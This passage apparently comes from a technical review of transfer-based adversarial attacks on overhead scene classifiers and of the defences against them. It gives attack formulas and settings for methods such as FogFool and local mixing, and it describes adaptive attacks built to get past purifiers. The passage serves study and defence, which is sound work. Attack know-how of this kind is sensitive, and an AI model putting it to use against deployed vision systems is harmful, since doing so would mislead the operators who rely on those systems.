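The attack computes gradients with respect to the untransformed pixels, so the chain rule reverses each shift or rotation before the gradients are added. The rest of the attack, usually momentum and sign steps, stays the same.

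Averaging reduces overfitting because many of the surrogate's flaws depend on the exact position of the pixels, while the features that identify a runway survive a small shift. Suppose the useful part of the gradient has length 1. A second part, of length 5, comes from flaws that change at random from copy to copy, and a third, of length 1, comes from flaws present in every copy. If the three parts are perpendicular, the cosine between one copy's gradient and the useful direction is 1/√27, or 0.19. Averaging 25 copies shrinks the random part to 1 and raises the cosine to 0.58. More copies can't raise it above 0.71, because the third part remains.

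The attacks differ mainly in the transformation:

- Input diversity (DIM or DI-FGSM) resizes the image and pads it at random.
- Admix blends in a small share of another, randomly chosen image but keeps the original label.
- Block shuffling and rotation (BSR) cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them.

In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared their own fog attack with several such attacks on scene classifiers. They attacked ResNet50, DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2 together, then tested the resulting images on AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet101, DenseNet201 and EfficientNet-B0. The table gives conditional success rates averaged over those five models.

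| Attack | Method | UCM (%) | NWPU-RESISC45 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | Momentum only | 35.08 | 57.10 |
| DI-FGSM | Random resizing and padding | 46.78 | 71.84 |
| TI-FGSM | Blurred gradient, which approximates an average over shifted copies | 50.60 | 76.25 |
| VMI-FGSM | Gradients from nearby points | 47.25 | 70.12 |

DI-FGSM and TI-FGSM gained 12 to 19 percentage points over momentum alone. In their standard forms, both need only one gradient per step, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. DI-FGSM uses a different randomly transformed copy of the image at each step, and the momentum term averages the gradients across steps.

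### Which transformations suit overhead images

A transformation is useful only if the surrogate still recognises the scene; otherwise, the gradient partly reflects damage done by the transformation. Most ground-level photographs have a natural top and bottom, which limits how far an attacker can rotate them, but overhead images have no fixed upright direction, so an attacker can rotate them freely, as DMFAA does. Zhuang and colleagues also trained their classifiers on vertically and horizontally flipped images, so those networks had already learned to recognise flipped scenes.

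Other common transformations are more likely to change the class of a scene, which often depends on texture and layout across the whole frame. Shuffling the blocks of an intersection image breaks up the roads that define it, although a shuffled forest image still shows a forest. Shrinking an image of a medium residential area makes the houses look closer together, as in a dense residential area. *Leveraging Spatial Invariance to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proposes transforming images at several scales and positions, since moving an object does not change its class. This reasoning applies better to an aircraft on an apron than to farmland that fills the frame.

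Fu, Liu and Lyu (2024) introduced SFCoT in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Remote Sensing Object Recognition via Spatial-Frequency Co-Transformation*. It combines spatial and frequency transformations to separate the object from its background, then transforms each part block by block. Its usual settings are ε = 16 and 30 steps of size 1.

SFCoT also works well on whole scenes. In Peng, Zhou and Wu's tests against ordinary CNNs, it beat their rather weak momentum baseline by 31 to 37 points and came within about 2 points of the feature-level attack BFA. Since many scenes have no object to separate, the block transformations may contribute more than the separation does. Running SFCoT with the same transformations but without the separation would test this.

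Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transferability Reinforcement of Adversarial Attacks for Remote Sensing Image Classification* that unclear boundaries between foreground and background make different networks rely on different cues, so a fixed set of transformations may fail to prevent overfitting. Their method, hierarchical transformation composition (HTC), uses small policy networks at several levels to choose the transformations one after another. They train these networks with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement-learning method, using a reward that combines losses from feature layers and the output layer.

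HTC uses its feature loss only to choose transformations, not to change the pixels directly. Fu and colleagues say this avoids weakening the attack. This might matter because, on UCM, Mixup-Attack fooled its own surrogate less often than I-FGSM did.

The HTC paper reports state-of-the-art results across several architectures on UCM and SIRI-WHU, another scene dataset. However, if the reward comes only from the surrogate, the policy networks can also overfit to the surrogate. L2T, which also learns combinations of transformations, did not always beat random warping on everyday photographs. A useful control for HTC would therefore choose randomly from the same transformations and compute the same number of gradients.

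### Local mixing on ships and aircraft

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Transferrable Adversarial Examples via Local Mixing and Logits Optimization*, object that blending two whole images can destroy the meaning of both. Their attack first applies a random change, such as rotation, scaling or cropping, to every image in a batch. It then blends a random rectangle of each image with the same rectangle of another:

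$$\tilde x_i = R_i \odot \big(\eta\, a_i + (1-\eta)\, b_i\big) + (1-R_i)\odot a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the altered image, $b_i$ is another from the batch, and $R_i$ is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside. With η = 0.5, the rectangle is an equal mixture of the two images and the rest of the altered image is unchanged. The attack averages 25 such gradients at each of 30 steps, or 750 in all, with ε = 16. Success rates rose as the number of copies increased from 5 to 25, then mostly levelled off.

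The attack also replaces cross-entropy with a loss that lowers the true class's score (logit). Liu and colleagues justify this by arguing that the cross-entropy gradient fades as the attack proceeds. Fading gradients are a known problem for targeted attacks, but this explanation doesn't fit an untargeted one. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. It is close to zero while the surrogate is confidently correct and approaches −1 as the attack succeeds.

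The logit loss may help for a different reason. Suppose the surrogate gives the true class a probability of 0.999 on one altered copy and 0.3 on another. The derivatives of cross-entropy with respect to the true-class logit are then −0.001 and −0.7, so the second copy dominates the average gradient. The logit loss gives both logits the same weight, so the attack makes better use of all 25 copies.

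A third component encourages smooth perturbations by blurring the perturbation with a small averaging filter and rewarding a large result. This favours uniform patches, because blurring leaves a patch of constant +16 unchanged but almost erases a checkerboard of +16 and −16.

Liu and colleagues used VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and Inception-ResNet-v2 in turn as surrogates and victims. They attacked only images that all the models had classified correctly. On the ship dataset FGSCR-42, the attack's transfer rate was on average 8.84 points higher than that of the best competing attack, and the largest gain was 25.81 points, for transfer from DenseNet-121 to VGG-19. On the aircraft dataset MTARSI, the average gain was 12.15 points and the largest was 32.28, for transfer from ResNet-50 to Inception-ResNet-v2.

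The ship results are a fairer comparison than the aircraft results, because Liu and colleagues took the aircraft figures for the competing attacks from the SFCoT paper. Some of the difference on aircraft may therefore come from separately trained networks. The attack's 750 gradients are less of a drawback than they might seem, because it took about as long as Admix in their timing test and transferred much better. But both datasets show individual objects against varied backgrounds, and the benefit of local mixing on whole scenes is still untested.

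### How FogFool makes adversarial fog

Zhuang and colleagues' FogFool attack begins with Perlin noise, a standard way of drawing clouds and smoke in computer graphics. It assigns a random direction to each point of a grid laid over the image. Each pixel's value depends on its position relative to the directions at the four surrounding grid points, blended smoothly. FogFool sums six layers of this noise, each with half the strength and twice the spatial frequency of the one before. The result is a fog mask *C* with broad banks of fog and some finer detail.

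The attack then whitens the mask and blends it with the image *x*, with all values on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$F = 0.8\,C + 0.2, \qquad x_{adv} = 0.6\,F + 0.4\,x$$

To make the fog adversarial, the attacker takes 20 steps, each time computing the gradient of the loss with respect to *C*, changing the mask by 1/255 in the direction of the accumulated gradient's sign, and then applying a slight blur. The attack changes the scene's pixels only through the fog.

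The 83.74% transfer rate in the paper's abstract is the average conditional rate over five victim networks on NWPU-RESISC45, without its cloud class. The attack used the same three surrogates together as in the earlier comparison, so the rate does not describe a single pair of networks. The next table compares FogFool with TI-FGSM, the rival attack with the highest average on both datasets.

| Victim | UCM, TI-FGSM (%) | UCM, FogFool (%) | NWPU-RESISC45, TI-FGSM (%) | NWPU-RESISC45, FogFool (%) |
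|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 19.41 | 44.20 | 48.44 | 74.64 |
| VGG16 | 40.56 | 41.84 | 73.67 | 76.13 |
| ResNet101 | 61.75 | 56.75 | 86.96 | 89.13 |
| DenseNet201 | 62.40 | 56.52 | 87.59 | 91.31 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 68.89 | 58.61 | 84.63 | 87.49 |
| Average | 50.60 | 51.58 | 76.25 | 83.74 |

Most of FogFool's lead comes from AlexNet. Without AlexNet, its lead falls from 7.5 points to 2.8 on NWPU-RESISC45, and it trails TI-FGSM by 5 points on UCM.

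### The fog and the perturbation inside it

Zhuang and colleagues set no pixel budget for FogFool and give none for the rival attacks. With their settings, only 40% of the scene's contrast remains. Where the mask is 0.5, for example, a dark pixel rises from 51 to 112 and a bright one falls from 204 to 173, so the gap between them shrinks from 153 grey levels to 61. An attack limited to ε = 16 can't make changes this large, so FogFool's rate should not be ranked with the rates of attacks under that limit.

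The part of FogFool's perturbation that depends on the gradient is much smaller than the random fog itself. Twenty steps of 1/255 can change the mask by at most 20/255, and blending multiplies this by 0.48. Optimisation therefore changes the final image by at most 9.6 grey levels compared with the same fog before optimisation.

The fog makes that faint perturbation more powerful. Suppose the classifier is linear and the fog itself does not favour any class. Cutting the contrast to 40% then cuts the true class's lead to 40%, but a perturbation of a given size still has its full effect. A change of 9.6 grey levels in the foggy image therefore does as much damage as a change of 24 in the clear one. Deep networks aren't linear, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows how fog could help an attack even if the fog's shape were irrelevant.

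Zhuang and colleagues tested unoptimised fog as a control, though not in the transfer experiment. They measured accuracy under random fog of increasing density, averaged over the two datasets. At the density used in the attack, most networks kept more than 90% of their clean accuracy, so hiding the scene probably explains only a small part of the 83.74% on its own. However, AlexNet, which provides most of FogFool's lead, could be one of the networks that lost more.

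A more informative control would add ordinary TI-FGSM perturbations, limited to 9.6 grey levels, to images with unoptimised fog. If these attacks transferred as well as FogFool, FogFool's advantage would come from fading the scene, not from how it optimises the fog.

### Does low-frequency structure explain the transfer?

Zhuang and colleagues attribute FogFool's transfer to low-frequency patterns, which change slowly across the image. They argue that these patterns disturb features that different networks share, whereas fine noise exploits details of the surrogate. The broad fog banks are low-frequency, but the optimisation barely alters them. It contributes the faint perturbation, which is only slightly blurred. The standard deviation of the blur is 0.7 pixels for the last step and builds up to about 3 pixels for the first, so the perturbation's patterns are far finer than a fog bank.

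Two other results support the weaker idea that smoother perturbations sometimes transfer better. TI-FGSM, which blurs its gradients, had the best average of the rival attacks. In Liu and colleagues' aircraft experiments, with ResNet-34 as the surrogate, strengthening the smoothness reward raised the success rate against Inception-ResNet-v2 from 47% to 75%. It did not help much against the VGG, ResNet and DenseNet models, where success rates were already above 90% and eventually declined as the reward was strengthened. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Attacks via Frequency-Consistent Regularization* (2026) reports better transfer when perturbations depend less on a particular mix of frequencies, but this does not specifically favour low frequencies.

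As direct evidence, Zhuang and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure how similarly the attack shifts features in the surrogates and the victim, with a higher score meaning more similar shifts. FogFool had the highest average on NWPU-RESISC45, at 0.449 compared with 0.382 for TI-FGSM. However, the differences in score don't match the differences in success rate. Against AlexNet, FogFool's score was slightly lower than TI-FGSM's (0.210 vs 0.217), yet its success rate was 26 points higher. Against EfficientNet-B0, its score was much higher (0.627 vs 0.419), but its success rate was only 3 points higher. The comparison also leaves out unoptimised fog, which might shift features similarly in all the networks too.

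The JPEG results also fit poorly with the low-frequency explanation. JPEG compression discards fine detail more readily than broad patterns. In white-box tests on UCM, compression at quality 50 cut FogFool's success rate against ResNet50 from 96.6% to 30.1%. The rates for PGD and AutoAttack, a combination of strong attacks, fell to 21.6% and 28.1%. FogFool's rate remained the highest, but an attack that worked mainly through broad patterns should have succeeded more often after compression.

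FogFool did much better against total variation minimisation, a filter that drops random pixels and rebuilds a smoother image from the rest. With half the pixels dropped, it still fooled DenseNet121 on 68.3% of images, compared with 22.8% for AutoAttack and 23.8% for PGD. The perturbation may have survived the filter, or the filter may have erased the little contrast the fog had left. Filtering images with unoptimised fog would help distinguish the two.

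### Clouds found by querying the victim

An earlier attack also used Perlin noise but did not need gradients. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a trained generator that turns 52 numbers into cloud shapes at five scales. Another six numbers set the mixture of scales and the thickness. The attacker starts with 100 random clouds, queries the victim model for class probabilities on each cloudy image, and combines the better clouds into new ones. The search ends when the model misclassifies the image or after 3,000 queries.

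The cloud attack's average conditional fooling rates were 90.72% on UCM and 94.73% on NWPU-RESISC45. FogFool has a lower transfer rate, but it does not use the victim's outputs. The cloud attack has no pixel budget either, although its search favours smaller changes.

On NWPU-RESISC45, successful searches averaged only 149 queries, about one and a half times the size of the starting population. For many images, one of the first random clouds or a close variant probably succeeded. Trying 100 random clouds without optimisation would show how much the search adds.

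Ma and colleagues also tested whether clouds optimised on one network fooled others without further queries. On NWPU-RESISC45, the average success rate over seven victims ranged from 42.53% with AlexNet as the surrogate to 70.22% with DenseNet201. On UCM, it ranged from 33.93% with RegNetX-400MF to 47.86% with ResNet101. The percentages match counts restricted to images that had already fooled the surrogate. For example, the rate from VGG16 to AlexNet on NWPU-RESISC45 is 78.95%, or 375 of the 475 images that fooled VGG16. These rates are therefore not directly comparable with FogFool's, which cover every image the victim originally classified correctly.

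Within both the ResNet and DenseNet families, larger networks made better surrogates. Ma and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples from more complex networks generalise better. Another possibility is that larger networks are harder to fool, so the search ends with thicker clouds, which would also fool other networks more often. Comparing surrogates at the same cloud thickness would distinguish between the two explanations.

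Ma and colleagues' JPEG results conflict with the claim that weather-like patterns survive compression better. They also used UCM and a quality setting of 50, and compression had little effect on BIM (also called I-FGSM). They suggest that compression may weaken clouds more than it weakens BIM's fine perturbations. However, the two papers used different networks and attack settings, and Ma and colleagues allowed BIM a budget of about 13 grey levels. Whether a perturbation survives compression may therefore depend as much on its size as on its smoothness.

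## What stops transferred examples

The operator of a scene classifier can train the network on perturbed images, clean each image before classifying it, or reject images that look suspicious. Researchers have tried all three on overhead scenes, but mostly against attackers who did not know about the defence.

### Adversarial training

In its standard form, adversarial training solves

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

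In adversarial training, the inner step searches for the most damaging perturbation within the budget, and the outer step adjusts the weights to classify the perturbed image correctly. This should move the decision boundary away from the training images. A transferred perturbation usually has less effect on the victim than a white-box one, so even a small shift in the boundary may stop it.

In 2021, Xu, Du and Zhang were the first to try this on scene classifiers. Their networks became much more resistant, but they tested only against single-step FGSM. A network that has learned to handle one large step may still fail against an iterative attack.

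*Robust Representation Learning Based on Deep Mutual Information for Scene Classification* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures for the accuracy that adversarial training loses on clean images. On UCM, ordinary training produced an accuracy of 82.8% on clean images and 72.7% on images perturbed with FGSM or PGD. Adversarial training produced 76.1% and 75.0%, a loss of 6.7 points on clean images and a gain of 2.3 on perturbed ones. At those rates, adversarial training raises overall accuracy only if attackers alter more than about three-quarters of all images.

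That comparison probably understates the benefit, because the attack was weak. It lowered the undefended network's accuracy by only 10 points, whereas I-FGSM often reduces white-box accuracy to almost zero. On SIRI-WHU, where the attack did more damage, adversarial training raised accuracy on perturbed images from 63.1% to 77.5%. Training and testing used the same attack algorithms, so these results don't show how well the defense works against unseen attacks.

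Li and colleagues propose a way to reduce this drawback. Their network learns similar features for clean and perturbed images, and it scored 80.9% and 80.3% on UCM. *Reconstruction Assisted and Distance Optimized Adversarial Training* (2023) describes an earlier variant that combines adversarial training with an image-reconstruction network, and reports that it resisted several attacks on UCM and AID better than other defences.

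### Cleaning the image with a trained denoiser

Purification removes the perturbation before the classifier receives the image, so the classifier doesn't need retraining. The simplest versions use standard image processing, such as JPEG compression, which greatly weakened even FogFool's fog. In *Distillation-Based Cross-Model Transferable Adversarial Attack for Remote Sensing Image Classification*, Peng, Zhou and Wu applied JPEG compression, total variation minimisation and coarser colour values to transferred images. They report that DMFAA still had the highest success rate of the attacks they compared.

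Xu, Yu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Task-Guided Denoising Network for Adversarial Defense of Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, trained a denoiser called TGDN specifically to remove adversarial perturbations. Let *T* be the denoiser and Φ a trained classifier whose weights stay fixed. The training loss has three parts:

- the average absolute difference between the pixels of *T*(*x*_adv) and those of the clean image;
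- the difference between Φ's internal features for the two images, with a weight of 0.001;
- the difference between Φ's class probabilities for the two images.

The last two parts matter because a denoised image can look perfect and still contain enough of the perturbation to mislead a classifier.

Xu and colleagues trained TGDN on I-FGSM images, with ResNet18 as Φ, and tested it on the Mixcut images in UAE-RS. The next table compares its accuracy with that of HiNet, a general denoiser with the same architecture, also trained on I-FGSM images. The averages cover 15 victim models, from AlexNet to RegNetX-16GF, and exclude ResNet18 because the UAE-RS images were generated using that architecture.

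| Test images and victims | No defence (%) | JPEG, quality 25 (%) | HiNet (%) | TGDN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCM, 15 victims | 28.2 | 38.8 | 57.2 | 68.7 |
| UCM, ResNet18 | 3.0 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| AID, 15 victims | 14.6 | 23.1 | 47.6 | 61.0 |
| AID, ResNet18 | 1.3 | 7.7 | 4.6 | 24.2 |

TGDN gained 11 to 13 points over HiNet on the 15 victims, so the extra losses probably help. Accuracy was still far lower than on clean images. For example, DenseNet121 reached 61.5% on the perturbed UCM images, while Xu and Ghamisi measured 97.0% for the same design on clean ones.

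The ResNet18 results suggest that TGDN weakens the perturbation without removing it. Enough remains to fool the network the attacker used to make it, while other networks are less sensitive to what is left. TGDN did badly here even though its training used a ResNet18.

TGDN was not trained on Mixcut-Attack, but the test conditions were similar to those in training. The training and test attacks both used five steps at a nominal perturbation level of 1. The test images came from a ResNet18, and the training images probably did too.

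Xu and colleagues do not report how accurately the victim models classify clean images after denoising. An operator would need that figure, because a system that can't detect which images are perturbed has to denoise them all.

### Cleaning the image with a diffusion model

A denoiser trained on one attack may fail on another. Yu, Ghamisi and Xu (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models*, avoid training on attacks by using a diffusion model, which learns to remove random noise from clean images. Their defence, UAD-RS, first adds noise to the suspicious image:

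$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_{adv} + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\eta$$

Here η is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 towards 0 as the noise level *t* rises. The noise hides the perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise in *t* steps, filling in what a clean overhead image would probably contain.

The noise level *t* must be high enough to remove the perturbation but low enough to preserve the textures that the classifier needs. Yu and colleagues considered values from 10 to 120, out of a maximum of 1,000. With the usual noise schedule, *t* = 10 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 5 or 6 grey levels, and *t* = 120 adds about 48.

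UAD-RS chooses the noise level by purifying 100 attacked images at each setting and selecting the setting whose purified images have features most like those of clean training images. The diffusion model is trained without attacked images, but this step needs a sample of them, which an operator facing a new attack would not have at first.

Yu and colleagues tested UAD-RS with AlexNet, ResNet18, DenseNet121 and RegNetX-400MF on UCM and AID. They attacked these models with five white-box methods, including FGSM, I-FGSM and Carlini–Wagner, and with Mixup-Attack and Mixcut-Attack. On AID, purification with UAD-RS raised the models' average accuracy from almost zero to 60% against I-FGSM, and from 14% to 43% against Mixcut-Attack.

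The transferred images were harder to purify, even though the white-box ones had done more damage to the undefended networks. This may be because white-box perturbations depend on precise patterns that a little noise disrupts, or because Mixcut's perturbations were larger.

These experiments also lack a result for purified clean images. UAD-RS worked best against an attack called Jitter, with an average accuracy of 74% on AID, compared with 94% on clean, unpurified images. If purifying a clean image does no more harm than purifying an attacked one, purification lowers accuracy on clean images by at most about 20 points.

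The diffusion model also needs training images similar to the ones it will clean. When Yu and colleagues used a model trained on UCM to purify AID images, accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points for I-FGSM and by 3 to 16 for Mixcut-Attack. Purification is also slow because each image passes through the model many times.

### Is the diffusion defence better than TGDN?

Yu and colleagues report that UAD-RS generally outperforms TGDN, but their TGDN results differ greatly from the original ones. The table compares accuracy on AID under Mixcut-Attack.

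| Victim | No defence, original paper (%) | TGDN, original paper (%) | No defence, Yu and colleagues (%) | TGDN, Yu and colleagues (%) | UAD-RS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 21.54 | 63.40 | 28.36 | 22.88 | 47.98 |
| ResNet18 | 1.28 | 24.22 | 2.64 | 19.76 | 34.84 |
| DenseNet121 | 10.30 | 58.16 | 0.02 | 14.46 | 31.54 |

In the second experiment, AlexNet was less accurate with TGDN than with no defence. The retrained denoiser may therefore have been faulty, in which case UAD-RS's lead on AID is only weak evidence that it is a better defence.

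The two experiments may also have used different adversarial images. Yu and colleagues say they took theirs from UAE-RS, which used ResNet18 to generate them. But their undefended DenseNet121 classified only 0.02% of the AID images correctly, fewer than ResNet18 did. That would make more sense if the images had been generated with DenseNet121. Testing both defences on the released files, with the same trained victim models, would show which defence is better.

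### Cleaning the features

Some recent defences work partly or wholly inside the classifier. *Improving adversarial robustness in remote sensing scene classification via non-local feature decoupling* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, published online in November 2025) uses non-local means to separate a layer's features into robust and non-robust parts. Non-local means replaces the features at each position with a weighted average of similar features elsewhere in the image. A row of houses produces similar features at many positions, so an irregular disturbance at one of them tends to average out.

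Discarding everything that the averaging removes would probably reduce clean accuracy, because non-robust features also help to identify the scene. The defence therefore uses self-attention to recover the useful part. It applies a soft threshold to the attention values:

$$S_\tau(a) = \mathrm{sign}(a)\,\max(|a|-\tau,\,0)$$

With τ = 0.1, for example, values of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05 become 0.8, 0.2 and 0, which removes weak connections. The network then adds the recovered information to the robust features. Wu and colleagues report better results than other defences against known and unknown attacks on UCM, AID and NWPU-RESISC45.

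*Dual-Domain Adversarial Purification for Robust Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) combines both approaches. It first cleans the pixels with a diffusion model designed to reduce suspicious fine detail. It then drops some of the classifier's shallow feature channels, especially those most vulnerable to attack. This addresses the remaining perturbation that seems to have caused TGDN to fail on ResNet18. The paper reports consistent gains on UCM and AID with several networks and attacks, and a good balance between clean and robust accuracy.

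Defences tested on everyday photographs still have much room for improvement. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that DiffPure, an early diffusion defence, scored 77.51% on clean ImageNet photographs and 30.15% under an attack with a pixel limit. The best method in the comparison scored 36.87% under attack.

### Rejecting suspicious images

A detector leaves the image unchanged and decides whether the classifier's answer is reliable. The detector in *Lie to Me* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) uses attack selectivity, the tendency of adversarial examples to be misclassified into particular classes.

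The method collects the classifier's confidence on clean and adversarial images, and fits a logistic regression for each class. If *s* is the confidence, the estimated probability that an image is clean is

$$P(\text{clean}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a+bs)}}$$

This equals one half at *s* = −*a*/*b*, which becomes the threshold for that class. If *a* = −16 and *b* = 20, the threshold is 0.8, and the system would flag an image that the classifier labels "dense residential" with a confidence of 0.7. Separate thresholds let the system be stricter about classes that adversarial examples are often assigned to, without rejecting more images of beaches.

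The related patent, Central South University's *A soft-threshold defense method for remote sensing image adversarial samples* (2022), claims to reduce the fooling rate to zero. That figure means little without the share of clean images rejected, because a system could reach zero by rejecting every image. For example, if 10 images in 10,000 are adversarial, a detector that rejects all of them and 3% of the clean images will reject about 310 images, about 300 of them clean.

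Rejecting predictions below a confidence threshold may work against transferred examples, since a perturbation that barely crosses the victim's decision boundary usually produces low confidence. However, an attacker can keep perturbing the image until the surrogate assigns the wrong label with very high confidence, and some of that confidence may transfer to the victim.

### Fixed images and attackers who know the defence

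An attack on a fixed dataset cannot respond to the defence. Let *D* be a purifier placed before the classifier *f*. The images in UAE-RS came from an attack that ignored *D*. An attacker who knows about the purifier can include it in the calculation:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} J\big(f(D(x+\delta)),\,y\big)$$

This is called an adaptive attack. It looks for perturbations that survive purification.

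For example, suppose a fine-grained perturbation adds 6 units to the victim's loss, a smooth one of the same size adds 2, and the label changes once the loss has risen by 1.5. An attacker who doesn't know about the purifier chooses the fine-grained one. If the purifier removes 90% of fine detail and leaves smooth patterns alone, only 0.6 units remain and the defence appears to work. An attacker who knows about the purifier chooses the smooth perturbation, which still adds 2 units and changes the label.

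Neither TGDN nor UAD-RS was tested against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with the defence in mind. Yu and colleagues used white-box attacks, but computed them on the classifier without the purifier. An attack that was absent from training may still have been designed without the defence in mind, which limits what Wu and colleagues' results on "unknown attacks" can establish.

Adversarial training is easier to test because the defence is part of the network's weights, so any white-box attack computed on the trained network is also computed against the defence. A serious test needs many more steps than the single step FGSM uses. Xu and colleagues warn that attackers can fool adversarially trained networks again with newly generated examples.

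Adaptive attacks on UAD-RS are harder to compute because its noise changes each time. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) handles random purifiers by averaging their responses over several runs. It finds that filters, compression and diffusion purifiers leave similar image regions open to attack, so an attacker may not need to know exactly which purifier the victim uses.

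Fixed datasets are still useful for comparing defences under identical conditions. They also represent an attacker who has no access to the system and hasn't considered its defences. This may be the most common kind of attacker.

But sharing the images is not enough to make results comparable. For the AID images in UAE-RS, Xu and Ghamisi reported 13.3% accuracy for RegNetX-16GF without a defence, while the TGDN paper reports 21.0%. The networks were probably trained separately. A benchmark would therefore need to release the victim networks' weights as well.

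An attacker can also adapt to a defense without access to the victim. UCM and AID are public, so the attacker can train a similar purifier on them, place it in front of a surrogate and compute perturbations through both. If the attacker suspects that the victim was adversarially trained, they can use an adversarially trained surrogate, which worked much better than a normally trained one against such victims on everyday photographs.

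The *Survey on Remote Sensing Scene Classification* (2026) still describes robustness to adversarial attacks as an open challenge. It calls for certified defences, which have mathematical guarantees, and for tests designed for overhead images. Such a test could attack each defence with the released UAE-RS images, then with examples transferred from a separately trained copy of the defence, and finally with a white-box attack on the whole system. A defence that withstood only the UAE-RS images would offer little protection once attackers learned what kind of defence it was.
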